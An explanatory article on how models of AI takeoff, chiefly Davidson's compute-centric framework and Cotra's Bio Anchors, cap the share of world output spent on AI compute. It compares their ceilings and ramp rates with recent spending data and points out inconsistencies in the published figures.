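# Limits on the share of world output spent on AI compute in models of AI takeoff

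## How spending on compute enters a model of AI takeoff

Models of AI takeoff forecast how quickly artificial intelligence will go from automating a modest part of human cognitive work to automating all of it. Several are economic growth models in which the main input to AI progress is compute, meaning the computing done by AI chips and, by extension, the chips and data centres that supply it. Compute costs money, so these models need a forecast of how much of the world's output will be spent on it.

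Modelers cannot forecast spending on AI compute from past trends alone, because it has grown so much faster than the economy. Since 2020, the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks trends in AI. The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of the world's annual output. GWP grows about 3% a year, so if AI spending kept rising by 70% a year from 1% of GWP, it would equal all of GWP in about nine years.

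Growth in spending on compute must eventually slow, though perhaps not soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes exponential growth in compute as technically feasible until around 2030. To project further ahead, a modeller has to decide at what level spending stops growing and how fast it reaches that level.

### From dollars to effective compute

The most detailed treatment of the problem is *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson measures takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes to their work profitable and could make them within a year if they prioritised them.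 Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. It corresponds to AI that could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output.

Davidson connects money to capabilities through effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). If algorithms improve tenfold between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP in 2025 does as much as ten did in 2020. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from Epoch AI, also converts dollars invested into effective compute and treats the result as a sufficient measure of what AI can do. This measure is a strong simplification. Davidson's version doesn't represent training data separately, and it assumes that better algorithms only reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

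The models then rest on an identity:

effective compute in the largest training run = algorithm quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(algorithm quality) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

The addition is exact only for continuous growth rates, where a quantity growing at rate g multiplies by e^(gt) over t years. Continuous and annual rates are nearly equal when growth is slow, but they differ considerably when it is as fast as in the AI industry. Growth of 70% over a year is a continuous rate of 53%, and a fivefold yearly increase is a continuous rate of 161%.

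Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year (a continuous rate of 161%) and training costs 3.5-fold (125%). On these figures, bigger budgets account for more than three quarters of the growth in physical training compute. Cheaper computing accounts for the rest, about 36 percentage points.

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates how much progress would slow once spending reaches its ceiling, using the growth rates in Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI. Algorithms, hardware and spending each grow at about 28% a year at first, so effective compute grows at 84%. At the ceiling, spending growth slows to 3% and growth in effective compute falls to 59%. Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to do every cognitive task needs four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) more effective compute than training AI able to do 20% of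 them. That increase would take 11 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one. Neither figure includes AI's own help with research, which shortens the time considerably in Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model.

Extra spending adds compute in proportion only if chip prices hold steady, and a rush to buy chips may raise them. Davidson sets this aside and treats growth in spending as growth in the number of chips. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026. When prices rise like this, the share of output spent on compute overstates how much additional computing the world has obtained.

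### The ceiling and the ramp rate

Two separate parameters determine how spending on compute grows in a model. The spending ceiling is the largest share of output that compute can take, and the ramp rate is how fast spending grows before it reaches the ceiling. A model with a high ceiling and a slow ramp can resemble one with a low ceiling and a fast ramp for years.

Suppose spending starts at a share s of GWP and grows at a continuous rate g, while GWP grows at a rate y. After t years the share is s × e^((g − y)t). Setting this equal to the ceiling c gives the time to reach it:

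t = ln(c / s) / (g − y)

In an illustrative case, spending on compute starts at 0.5% of GWP and has a ramp rate of 22% a year, while GWP grows at 3%. The ramp rate is Davidson's central guess for growth in world spending on compute after "wake-up", the point at which investors and governments see AI's economic potential. The share of GWP spent on compute then grows at 19% a year. It reaches a ceiling of 1% in ln(2)/0.19, or about 3.6 years, and a ceiling of 10% in ln(20)/0.19, or about 15.8 years.

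| Ramp rate (continuous) | Years to a 1% ceiling | Years to a 10% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 42.8 |
| 22% | 3.6 | 15.8 |
| 40% | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| 53% | 1.4 | 6.0 |

Davidson would be surprised by a ramp rate below 10% or above 40%. The last row is the hyperscalers' recent 70% a year.

The time spending takes to reach the ceiling depends on the ceiling's logarithm, so at a 22% ramp rate, a tenfold higher ceiling adds about 12 years, whatever the starting share. The ramp rate scales the whole time. In a ten-year forecast, a 10% ceiling has no effect at a 22% ramp rate because spending never reaches it, but at 53% it starts to limit spending after six years.

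The formula also shows that higher spending can close only a small part of the gap in effective compute if the ceiling is low. Raising spending from 0.5% to 1% of GWP adds 0.3 orders of magnitude, and raising it from 0.5% to 10% adds 1.3. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, most of the increase has to come from better algorithms, cheaper hardware, a larger economy, or a larger share of existing chips for the largest run.

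Davidson's summary leaves the arithmetic ambiguous because he applies the three-year doubling behind the 22% to dollars in one place and to the share of GDP in another. If the share grows at 22%, there is no GWP growth to subtract, and the share reaches the two ceilings after 3.2 and 13.6 years. Readers can try other values in the public playground that accompanies Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

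### Why published shares are hard to compare

A statement such as "compute takes 1% of output" can mean several things, and the differences between these meanings are larger than many of the disagreements between models.

Davidson models spending on the largest training run as world spending on compute multiplied by the training share, which is the fraction of the world's AI compute that the run uses. Davidson thinks a realistic maximum for this share is about 10%, for example 30% of the world's compute for four months. At that share, a ceiling of 1% of gross world product for a single run is equivalent to a ceiling of 10% for all compute. Spending on the largest run grows at about 97% while the training share is rising, then at 22%, the same rate as world spending on compute.

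There is room for such a shift, but it is limited. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, including research, training and running its models for customers. If OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's stock.

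**Purchases or yearly costs.** Building a gigawatt of server capacity costs about $44 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Owning and running a data centre of that size costs about $8.5 billion a year in a separate Epoch AI model, which spreads the purchase over the life of the equipment. Each dollar spent on servers adds 24 cents to the yearly cost, and each dollar spent on buildings adds 13 cents, including a return on the capital. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

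During a rapid build-out, yearly spending on new servers exceeds the yearly cost of using the installed ones. Suppose servers last five years and cost 24 cents a year for each dollar of purchase price. If purchases did not grow, the yearly cost would be 1.2 times the year's purchases. If purchases grow at a continuous rate of 53% a year, most of the equipment is new and the yearly cost is about 0.4 times purchases. Davidson treats the ceiling as a limit on rent for chips, so anyone who compares it with current capital spending will think the ceiling is closer than it is.

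In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) use the rental approach for the United States. They use electricity consumption to estimate how many hours AI chips ran, then value those hours at rental prices. The total rises from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 144% a year, twice the growth rate of hyperscalers' capital spending. Part of the difference is probably that the stock of AI chips was small before Nvidia's sales jumped in 2023, and a small stock can grow faster than purchases of new chips. Hyperscalers' budgets also include a base of spending unrelated to AI.

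The cost of an individual training run also depends on how the hardware is counted. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) counts only the part of the hardware's value that each run uses up, and finds that this amortised cost has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. The purchase price of the cluster is far higher, because the same chips go on to do other work.

**American or world output.** Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts AI investment in 2026 at 0.9% of world GDP. The $581 billion of it located in the United States is 1.8% of US GDP. Epoch AI divides worldwide spending by US GDP and gets 3%. The usual headline number, hyperscalers' capital spending of $794 billion, measures neither American nor worldwide AI investment, because it omits private and foreign companies but includes what American firms build abroad and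 some spending unrelated to AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that it understates the global total by about $200 billion and overstates the American one by about as much. Converting a spending limit is simpler. Davidson equates the limit in Bio Anchors, 1% of US GDP, with 0.25% of world GDP.

Of the $44 billion that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs, about $30 billion goes on computing hardware and $14 billion on everything else, such as buildings, cooling and land. A share of world output that covers only the hardware must therefore be multiplied by about 1.5 to be comparable with one that covers the whole site. The multiplier is larger if the share covers only the AI chips inside the servers.

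Official statistics, by contrast, cover too much. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, but some of this equipment would exist without AI. To isolate the AI part of computer purchases, Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend and attributes everything above it to AI. Goldman Sachs' economists instead subtract what hyperscalers spent in 2022. Both methods will undercount AI spending if companies have cut their ordinary computing budgets to pay for it.

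### A limit on the share does not limit the dollars

A ceiling limits spending on AI compute to a fixed fraction of each year's gross world product (GWP), so once spending reaches the ceiling, it grows as fast as GWP. At 3% GWP growth, the spending limit doubles every 23 years. Davidson expects AI that can do all cognitive tasks to push GWP growth to 30% or more, and at 30% the limit would double about every 2.3 years.

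In the Full Takeoff Model, AI starts to raise spending on compute before full automation. More compute lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output, and higher output pays for more compute. If GDP growth rises from 3% to 7%, growth in spending on the largest run also rises by four percentage points. Davidson roughly estimates that automating half of all tasks would multiply GDP by two to eight. A ceiling of 1% of GDP would then allow as much spending as a ceiling of 2% to 8% would have allowed before that growth.

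Physical capital limits this loop because, in the model, machinery and equipment perform a fixed fraction of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional capital would raise GDP only about sixfold.

The timing of extra output may matter more than the eventual size of the economy, because the output has to arrive before spending reaches its limit. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have absorbed the compute that others now use, keeping their compute growing fourfold a year would require AI capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. If AI does not, and spending levels off, the stock of compute can still grow for some years as new and better chips arrive, but more slowly than the growth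 that produced today's models.

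## The low ceiling: one percent of US GDP for one training run

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set a low spending ceiling in her Bio Anchors report. Bio Anchors forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. For each year, it compares the compute needed to train such a model with the compute a single developer could afford. Cotra gives the compute needed as a wide probability distribution, based on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. She gives the affordable compute as a single number for each year, which depends on the most that anyone would spend on one training run.

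Her ceiling on that spending is 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, or about $200 billion at the time. It covers only the compute for the final training run, not salaries, data or preliminary experiments.

### How Cotra reached the figures

Cotra's projected spending on a single training run starts at $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars. The most expensive published run before her report, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, cost about $1 million, so spending would have to double roughly every six months to reach $1 billion by 2025. Cotra thought this rate was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies like Google. She expected promising research results to persuade several companies to pay for runs costing a few hundred million dollars before the models earned much.

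For 2040, Cotra estimated how much a company could raise if it saw a chance to train a transformative model. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash. She guessed that such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a single risky venture, or $100 billion to $500 billion. A whole project might therefore cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040. Because she expected a project to cost two to ten times as much as the compute for its final training run, she settled on $100 billion for the run.

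Growth from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years requires a doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra rounds this to two years in her text, and Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report repeats that figure. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), which compares Cotra's assumptions with those of professional-grade forecasters, gives the input to her model as 2.5 years. Over the 15 years to 2040, spending on a run would grow from $1 billion to $181 billion if it doubled every two years, but to $64 billion if it doubled every 2.5 years.

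Cotra based the ceiling on state projects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo program cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Transformative AI would probably be worth more to a government than either, so she raised the figure to 1% of GDP a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total. If the whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, that run can cost 1% of one year's GDP. The low ceiling therefore allows for a project nearly as large, relative to the economy, as Manhattan and Apollo combined.

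Growth slows gradually as spending nears the ceiling, then settles at 3% a year, roughly the average growth of the US economy in recent decades. Without the gradual slowdown, spending that doubled every 2.5 years from 2025 would reach the ceiling around 2046. The ceiling therefore has little effect on Cotra's forecasts for the 2020s and 2030s, which depend on the starting value and the ramp rate.

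Cotra considered using a share of GWP instead. She would then have wanted a lower percentage, because she expected countries to coordinate less well with each other than people within one country do. She kept national GDP because it offered more precedents. She was quite unsure about this, and described a better method that she had not carried out. A modeller could estimate the value that a transformative model would create and how much of it the developer would capture, then work out what a rational firm would invest. Cotra guessed that real firms would invest less, since they might be unable to raise the money.

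### Revisions and lower forecasts

Cotra's 2022 update moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. But after a sharp fall in technology shares, she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was somewhat less likely than she had before.

The same update raised her estimate for 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, so a given spending ceiling allowed almost ten times as much compute. She had based the old figure on a chip that was about to be superseded, on rental prices two to three times what large companies pay, and on developers using only a third of their chips' capacity.

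Cotra offered a conservative case of $300 million for readers who found $1 billion in 2025 too high. She also published her spreadsheet so they could enter their own values.

Hadshar did this with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. About 30 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, predicted the cost of the largest AI experiment. Their median forecast was $35 million for 2024, and their forecasts for later years implied that the cost would double every 8.4 years. At that rate, the largest experiment would cost only about $300 million in 2050.

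With these and the superforecasters' other inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090. Slower spending growth accounts for more of the delay than any other input Hadshar replaced. When asked directly, the superforecasters thought transformative AI much less likely by 2070 than the model implies with their inputs, so they may not have accepted the rest of the model.

Many of the superforecasters multiplied the cost of existing training runs by a modest factor, whereas Cotra started with what companies could afford and worked backwards. Her method has done better so far. By 2023, the largest run had cost more than the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024.

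### The case for a low ceiling

A single organisation takes on the risk of a training run, so the whole industry's spending is a poor guide to how much will be spent on one. A company could spend 1% of US GDP on a run only if it were extraordinarily large or had investors willing to put an extraordinary amount into one project. A government could raise the money more easily but might not try. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program are among the few technical projects that a state has funded on this scale, which suggests that they are closer to an upper bound than to a typical case.

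Even the $1 billion training run at the start of Cotra's spending path looked expensive in 2020. If a project cost ten times as much as its final run, the whole project would have cost $10 billion, almost 40% of the $26 billion that Google was then spending on research and development each year.

The return on a single run is also hard to predict, because nobody knows in advance exactly what a much larger model will be able to do. A developer that misjudges one large run loses everything it spent on it, but dividing the same money among smaller runs would let it learn from each. Some XPT forecasters expected AI systems to become modular for reasons like this, with many modest training runs producing parts that work together. Total spending could then rise a lot while the largest run stayed fairly cheap. Others pointed out that researchers rarely think it wise to train for more than a few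 months, which limits how much compute a run can use on a given set of chips.

These arguments support a low ceiling on spending for one training run, but they are much weaker evidence about how much the world will spend on AI compute in total. A modeller who uses Cotra's 1% as a limit on all AI spending is applying it to something she did not estimate.

### Davidson's objection

Davidson thinks spending would keep growing quickly past Cotra's ceiling because AI systems well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output. By the time a developer was deciding whether to pay for a run at the ceiling, earlier models would already have enormous economic value. Davidson therefore lets spending on the largest run rise to about 1% of GWP, four times Cotra's limit.

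The sums make this plausible. One percent of US GDP is now about $320 billion. If one developer captured 5% of the $10 trillion a year that AI could add to world output at the start of Davidson's takeoff, it would take in $500 billion a year, enough to pay for a training run that cost that 1% in about eight months. The whole project would cost five times as much as the run, or a little over three years of the same revenue.

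Cotra thought firms would underinvest because they could not raise enough capital, but a firm with $500 billion in annual revenue has much less need to borrow.

Whether the run would be worth the money depends on what the new model would add, and revenue from existing models is only indirect evidence of that. A developer with very profitable models might do better to buy chips to serve more customers, or to run many experiments instead of one giant training run. Competition could also pass most of the value on to users, leaving developers with far less than 5%. The $10 trillion figure also depends on businesses deploying AI wherever it is profitable, which could take years.

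Davidson's scenario exposes a separate problem with Bio Anchors. Cotra's ceiling grows at 3% a year regardless of how AI affects the economy, even though her report is about AI that would transform it. It would be easy to let GDP respond to AI, but even a doubling of US GDP would add only 0.3 orders of magnitude of compute. A much higher ceiling would also require spending a larger share of output.

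On balance, Davidson's objection is a good reason not to treat 1% of US GDP as a permanent maximum. It is weaker for the next few years, because the revenue has to arrive before it can be spent. It may also matter less than the size of the disagreement suggests, because in Davidson's simulations AI can usually do all cognitive tasks before the largest training run costs as much as his ceiling allows.

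### Has spending run ahead of the forecast?

Cotra's forecast was too high at first. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a training run costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021, but Hadshar reports that Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run to date was still below $100 million in 2023. That estimate was above the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million.

The last row of this table gives a rough cost for the largest runs since, extrapolated from that range. The low estimate starts at $35 million and grows 2.4-fold a year, and the high estimate starts at $100 million and grows 3.5-fold a year. Both growth rates are Epoch AI's estimates for training costs.

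| | 2025 | 2026 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2.5-year doubling | $1 billion | $1.3 billion | 32% |
| XPT superforecasters, 8.4-year doubling | $38 million | $41 million | 9% |
| Extrapolation from 2023 | $0.2–1.2 billion | $0.5–4.3 billion | 140–250% |

The extrapolation is crude but good enough to rule out the superforecasters' path. Cotra's $1 billion is near the top of the range for 2025, and her figure for 2026 is well inside that year's range. The cost of the largest run has probably reached her forecast and may have exceeded it.

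Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the report, also calls her forecast of spending growth "pretty close". It says her dates were too late mainly because algorithms improved by about 200% a year, when she had expected 30%.

Spending is likely to grow faster than Cotra projected. She expected it to rise rapidly until 2025 and then slow to 32% growth a year, but hyperscalers' capital spending is still growing by about 70% a year. Cotra thought one company might borrow $100 billion to $500 billion for a transformative project. The hyperscalers' $794 billion for 2026 is spread across several companies, and much of it pays for chips that serve customers, but the industry has still found it easier to raise money than her reasoning implied.

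AI investment in the United States already exceeds 1% of GDP, but Cotra's ceiling applies to a single training run. A run costing $1 billion to $4 billion equals about 0.003% to 0.013% of US GDP, so spending per run would have to rise roughly 80-fold to 320-fold to reach the ceiling. If the largest run costs $1 billion in 2026 and that figure grows 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold a year, it would reach the ceiling between 2031 and 2033, more than a decade earlier than on Cotra's path.

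At $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, spending $320 billion on a four-month run would take about 110 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Epoch AI has estimated that a US national project, funded by the government at the peak rates of Manhattan or Apollo, could assemble the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027. These would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7 gigawatts. Using all of them for four months would cost about $21 billion, or one fifteenth of Cotra's ceiling.

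## The high ceiling: ten percent of world output, reasoned from wages

Cotra asks how much money one organisation could raise for a training run. Davidson instead asks what the whole world would pay for computing if AI did the work that human brains do now, and uses the answer to set a limit on the largest run. His Full Takeoff Model lets world spending on compute rise to 10% of gross world product (GWP), or about $10 trillion a year by his estimate, and spending on the largest run rise to about 1% of GWP.

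### From wages to ten percent

The *Takeoff speeds report* makes this argument in only a few lines. Wages account for about 60% of output. If AI came to play a similar role to human brains, the world might pay a comparable share of output to rent the chips that AI runs on. Davidson lowers this to 10% because running AI has costs besides chips, and because the world might pay less for AI's work than it now pays people. Extra thinking might be worth little, for example, if there were too few machines or materials to act on it.

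He doesn't say how much of the reduction each reason accounts for. If chips made up half the cost of AI's work, and that work earned a third of what people's work earns today, spending on chips would be 10% of output. If both fractions were 70%, it would be 29%. Nothing in the argument favours either pair of fractions.

The starting figure of 60% may also be too high. When Davidson estimates the value of automating a given fraction of tasks, he assumes that labour receives about half of GDP. Part of that pays for physical work, which AI could not take over without robots.

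### The largest run's share of the world's compute

Davidson considers his 10% limit on the training share somewhat aggressive, but expects developers to have strong economic reasons to pool chips for very large runs. OpenAI would have had to devote all its chips to a single run for eight to twelve months to reach that limit, given its share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The limit matters because the further the current training share is below it, the more a developer can enlarge its biggest run without anyone making more chips. For the *Takeoff speeds report*, Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, estimated how much computing all the world's chips could do in a year. He got about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for stand-alone graphics processors, and ten times as much when he included the weaker processors in phones and other devices. A tenth of those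 totals was 1,000 to 10,000 times the largest published training run in mid-2022.

Davidson expected this room for the training share to grow to shrink to between 10-fold and 100-fold by 2030, because spending on the largest run would grow about 400-fold while the world's compute grew about fivefold. Much of that shrinkage may already have happened. Korinek and McKelvey value AI computing in the United States in 2025 at $219 billion. The largest run that year probably cost between $0.2 billion and $1.2 billion, or 0.1% to 0.5% of that total. On these figures the training share could still rise roughly 20-fold to 100-fold, and somewhat more if computing in other countries were included. Davidson's figure for 2022 was larger partly because it counted many chips that nobody used for AI.

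### Wake-up and the two phases that follow

The Full Takeoff Model advances in small time steps. At each step it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, then the percentage of cognitive tasks AI can now do, and then updates output, research and spending. Spending follows one set of growth rates before wake-up and a faster set afterwards.

Davidson places wake-up at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. He values each 1% at about $500 billion a year, so AI at that point could add about $3 trillion a year to world output. He expects investment to jump because he thinks investors and governments were badly underestimating AI. When he wrote, the market for AI chips was worth only about $20 billion a year. Investors would notice by the time AI was adding tens of trillions of dollars to output, and probably earlier, after impressive demonstrations.

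After wake-up, spending on the largest run grows in two phases. At first, developers rapidly raise the training share while the world makes more chips. Once the training share reaches its limit, the largest run can grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips. Davidson's central guess is that this stock grows 22% a year. He believes manufacturing will limit the supply of compute at this stage and that buyers would gladly pay for more.

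In a simple version of the model, where AI does not help with research, effective compute in the largest run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the training share is rising, and by 0.4 once it stops. If the training share has room to grow tenfold, that growth takes about three years. In that time, effective compute grows by roughly two of the four orders of magnitude in Davidson's effective FLOP gap, and the other two take about five more years. If the training share started at its limit, the whole gap would take ten years instead of eight.

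Takeoff could be much faster if the gap is small and there is plenty of room to scale up training. Davidson imagines a developer buying most of a year's output from Nvidia or TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and training a model with 100 times the compute of any before it. That single run could close a gap of two orders of magnitude. Scaling up training runs early would rule this out by using up the room before AI becomes very capable. Davidson doesn't recommend it, because large runs might also bring wake-up forward and leave less time for safety research.

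Wake-up also raises the growth rate of spending on hardware research from about 4% a year to 17%, until that spending reaches its own ceiling. The share of the world's compute that runs AI systems doing software research rises quickly too, to a limit of about 20%.

Modeling a change of mood as a single switch, wake-up, is convenient, but the switch is hard to find in data. Davidson admits that nobody can straightforwardly measure the percentage of tasks that AI could readily automate. Investment doesn't clearly identify wake-up either, since hyperscalers' budgets are already growing faster than the model's spending on chips does after wake-up. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments Davidson received, suggests measuring takeoff from wake-up by default, which would at least give readers one fewer threshold to track.

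### Conflicting numbers

Davidson's main report and his summary give different values for several of these limits, and the main report also disagrees with itself.

| Assumption | *Takeoff speeds report* | Davidson's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on all compute | 10% of GWP, but 30% in places | 10%, implied by the two limits on the largest run |
| Ceiling on the largest run | 3% of GWP | about 1% of GWP |
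| Ceiling on hardware research | 3% of GWP | 1% of GWP |
| Growth of the training share | 110% a year, then 75% in the section's totals | threefold a year, equated with 72% |

The figure of 30% looks like a remnant of an earlier draft. Right after stating the ceiling of 10%, Davidson asks "Why 30%?" and then explains why he chose 10%. In a footnote on the training share, he still assumes that the world might spend 30% of GWP on compute, and so arrives at 3% for the largest run.

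The ceiling on hardware research seems to have the same origin. Davidson starts with the chip industry, which earned about $550 billion a year and spent about $70 billion on research. He calls this a ratio of six, although it is nearly eight. If chip revenue grew to $30 trillion, a ratio of six would put research at $5 trillion. He halves that to $2.5 trillion, or 3% of GWP, because the world spends only about $2 trillion a year on all research.

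But $30 trillion is roughly 30% of GWP. With the 10% ceiling, revenue would peak at $10 trillion, and the same steps would give about $0.8 trillion for research, or 1% of GWP. That is the value in the summary, so Davidson may have corrected the number there and not in the main report. The difference would take a long time to affect spending. If GWP stays the same, research spending that grows 17% a year from $70 billion reaches the lower ceiling after about 15 years and the higher one after about 21. In Davidson's best-guess simulation, AI goes from 20% to 100% of tasks in about five years.

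The conflict over the training share has a more immediate effect, because it changes how long the fast phase lasts. A threefold yearly increase is a continuous growth rate of 110%, not 72%. The share takes about two years to rise tenfold at 110% and about three at 75%.

The model's code does not resolve these conflicts, because the ceilings are inputs that users can change. According to the instructions for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, which carry a "work in progress" warning, users copy a spreadsheet of inputs, change whatever they like and point the program at their copy. Anyone who quotes a result therefore needs to know which spreadsheet produced it. Epoch AI describes the conservative and aggressive values in its spreadsheet as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, but in the summary, Davidson treats them as the outer limits of what he samples.

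The published results differ too. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies the playground, gives a median date of 2045 for full automation and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, while Davidson's summary gives 2043 and 2.9 years. The differences are small for such an uncertain forecast, but they suggest that there was never one definitive set of inputs.

This is probably because, as the reviewer commented, different sections seemed to have grown "organically" over time, each with a slightly different conceptual framework. The reviewer also wanted more validation, for example by starting the model in 2012 and comparing its output with what happened over the following decade. That could test some of the growth rates but not the ceilings, because spending on AI in those years was far below them.

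Davidson describes the numbers in this part of his report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and says that one significant figure would suit them better than two. Raising the ceiling from 10% to 30% roughly triples the compute the world could buy, which equals about six years of growth at his central ramp rate. The reasoning supports either value about equally well, so 10% is best read as somewhere between a few percent and a few tens of percent.

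### Would AI earn as much as people do?

An hour of AI's work could become far cheaper than an hour of human work. Davidson calculates that when he wrote, renting enough chips to match a human brain already cost only about $10 an hour. His best-guess assumptions imply that by the time developers train AI that can do every cognitive task, the world will have enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies of it. If the world spent $10 trillion a year on that compute, each copy would cost about a dollar a year. Companies selling AI's work would undercut one another, and customers would have little reason to pay anything close to a human wage.

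Total spending on AI could be large even at a low price, because customers might use enormous amounts of it. The total depends on how quickly additional cognitive work loses value as it becomes more abundant. Economists associate this with the Baumol effect, in which tasks that become much more productive tend to take a smaller share of spending, and more money goes to the tasks that remain scarce. Davidson notes that the share spent on tasks that AI automates will shrink in this way.

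The kind of production function he uses makes it possible to estimate how far the share would fall. It has a parameter, ρ, that describes how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that cognitive work earns 60% of output today and capital earns 40%, that prices are competitive, and that AI multiplies the amount of cognitive work per unit of capital by x. With ρ = −0.5, Davidson's best guess for how tasks combine in the economy, the share of output paid for cognitive work is:

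share = 0.6x^(−0.5) / (0.6x^(−0.5) + 0.4)

| Cognitive work per unit of capital, compared with today | Share of output paid for it |
|---|---|
| 1 times | 60% |
| 10 times | 32% |
| 100 times | 13% |
| 1,000 times | 4.5% |
| 10,000 times | 1.5% |

This version is much simpler than the full model, but it matches another of Davidson's guesses. With unlimited cognitive work and no additional capital, output rises 6.25-fold, close to his estimate of about sixfold.

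In this calculation, payments for cognitive work fall to 10% of output when there is about 180 times as much cognitive work per unit of capital as today. Ten trillion copies of AI would be more than 1,000 for every person alive. If they all did ordinary economic work and the capital stock had not grown, payments for their work would total around 4% of output, and only part of that would pay for chips. A larger capital stock would raise the share. A ceiling of 10% is therefore plausible for a world with moderately abundant AI, but probably too high for one with as much AI as Davidson expects.

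The comparison with wages works better if chips are scarce. If strong demand pushed chip prices back up, chip owners could charge close to the full value of the work AI does. The world might then spend 10% of its output on compute, but much of the money would go on higher prices for the same chips, an effect the model doesn't include.

The argument also describes an economy in which AI has already taken over the work of human brains, but the ceiling has to limit spending during the transition. When AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, the wages for those tasks come to about 12% of output. Davidson's sixfold reduction would leave 2% for compute, and a tenth of that, or 0.2% of GWP, for the largest run. That is slightly less than Cotra's limit of 0.25%, which Davidson rejected as too low.

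So at the start of takeoff, current earnings would not justify his higher ceiling. Investors would have to spend well ahead of revenue, expecting AI to do much more soon. They may well do so, since companies often build capacity before they have customers for it. But then the limit depends on how much investors are willing to risk, which is hard to infer from wages.

### Rent on old chips, spending on new ones

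Davidson's ceiling applies to yearly rent, but he estimates the growth rate leading up to it mostly from evidence about production, such as chip makers' revenue and the time needed to build a factory. He points out that if production grows at a constant rate, the stock of chips eventually grows at the same rate, so he can use evidence about one to estimate the growth of the other. The full model tracks production and the stock separately.

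If servers last five years, as in the earlier example, purchases growing by 22% a year are still about 1.4 times the yearly rent. So when rent reaches 10% of GWP, the world is spending nearly 14% of GWP on new servers. From then on, rent can grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grows by 3% a year, purchases have to fall by more than half at once, because most of the new servers had been expanding the stock.

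A chip maker that expected spending to hit a ceiling would not keep building factories at full speed until it did. Lenders would be wary too, since a factory takes years to build and many more to pay for itself. Spending would probably slow down well before it reached the ceiling, and would slow down earlier if investors expected a lower ceiling. A model with a fixed ramp rate up to a fixed ceiling can't represent this slowdown.

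### What the model leaves out

Davidson's simulations usually reach full automation before spending hits the ceiling, which is unsurprising given how low spending starts. The $20 billion market for AI chips was about 0.02% of GWP and would have taken more than 30 years to reach the ceiling at his central ramp rate. Even the revenue of the entire chip industry would have taken about 14 years at that rate.

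The ceiling therefore matters mainly in slow scenarios, where AI that can do every task requires far more compute than Davidson expects, or where research yields less. An error in the ceiling would have little effect on his central forecast. But the fact that simulations rarely reach 10% is no evidence that 10% is right, since they would reach 30% even more rarely.

AI investment has also risen to almost 1% of GWP. If that share grew 22% a year, it would reach 10% in about 12 years, or somewhat longer if measured in rent. But if spending kept growing as fast as it has recently, the ceiling could start to matter within a takeoff of ordinary length.

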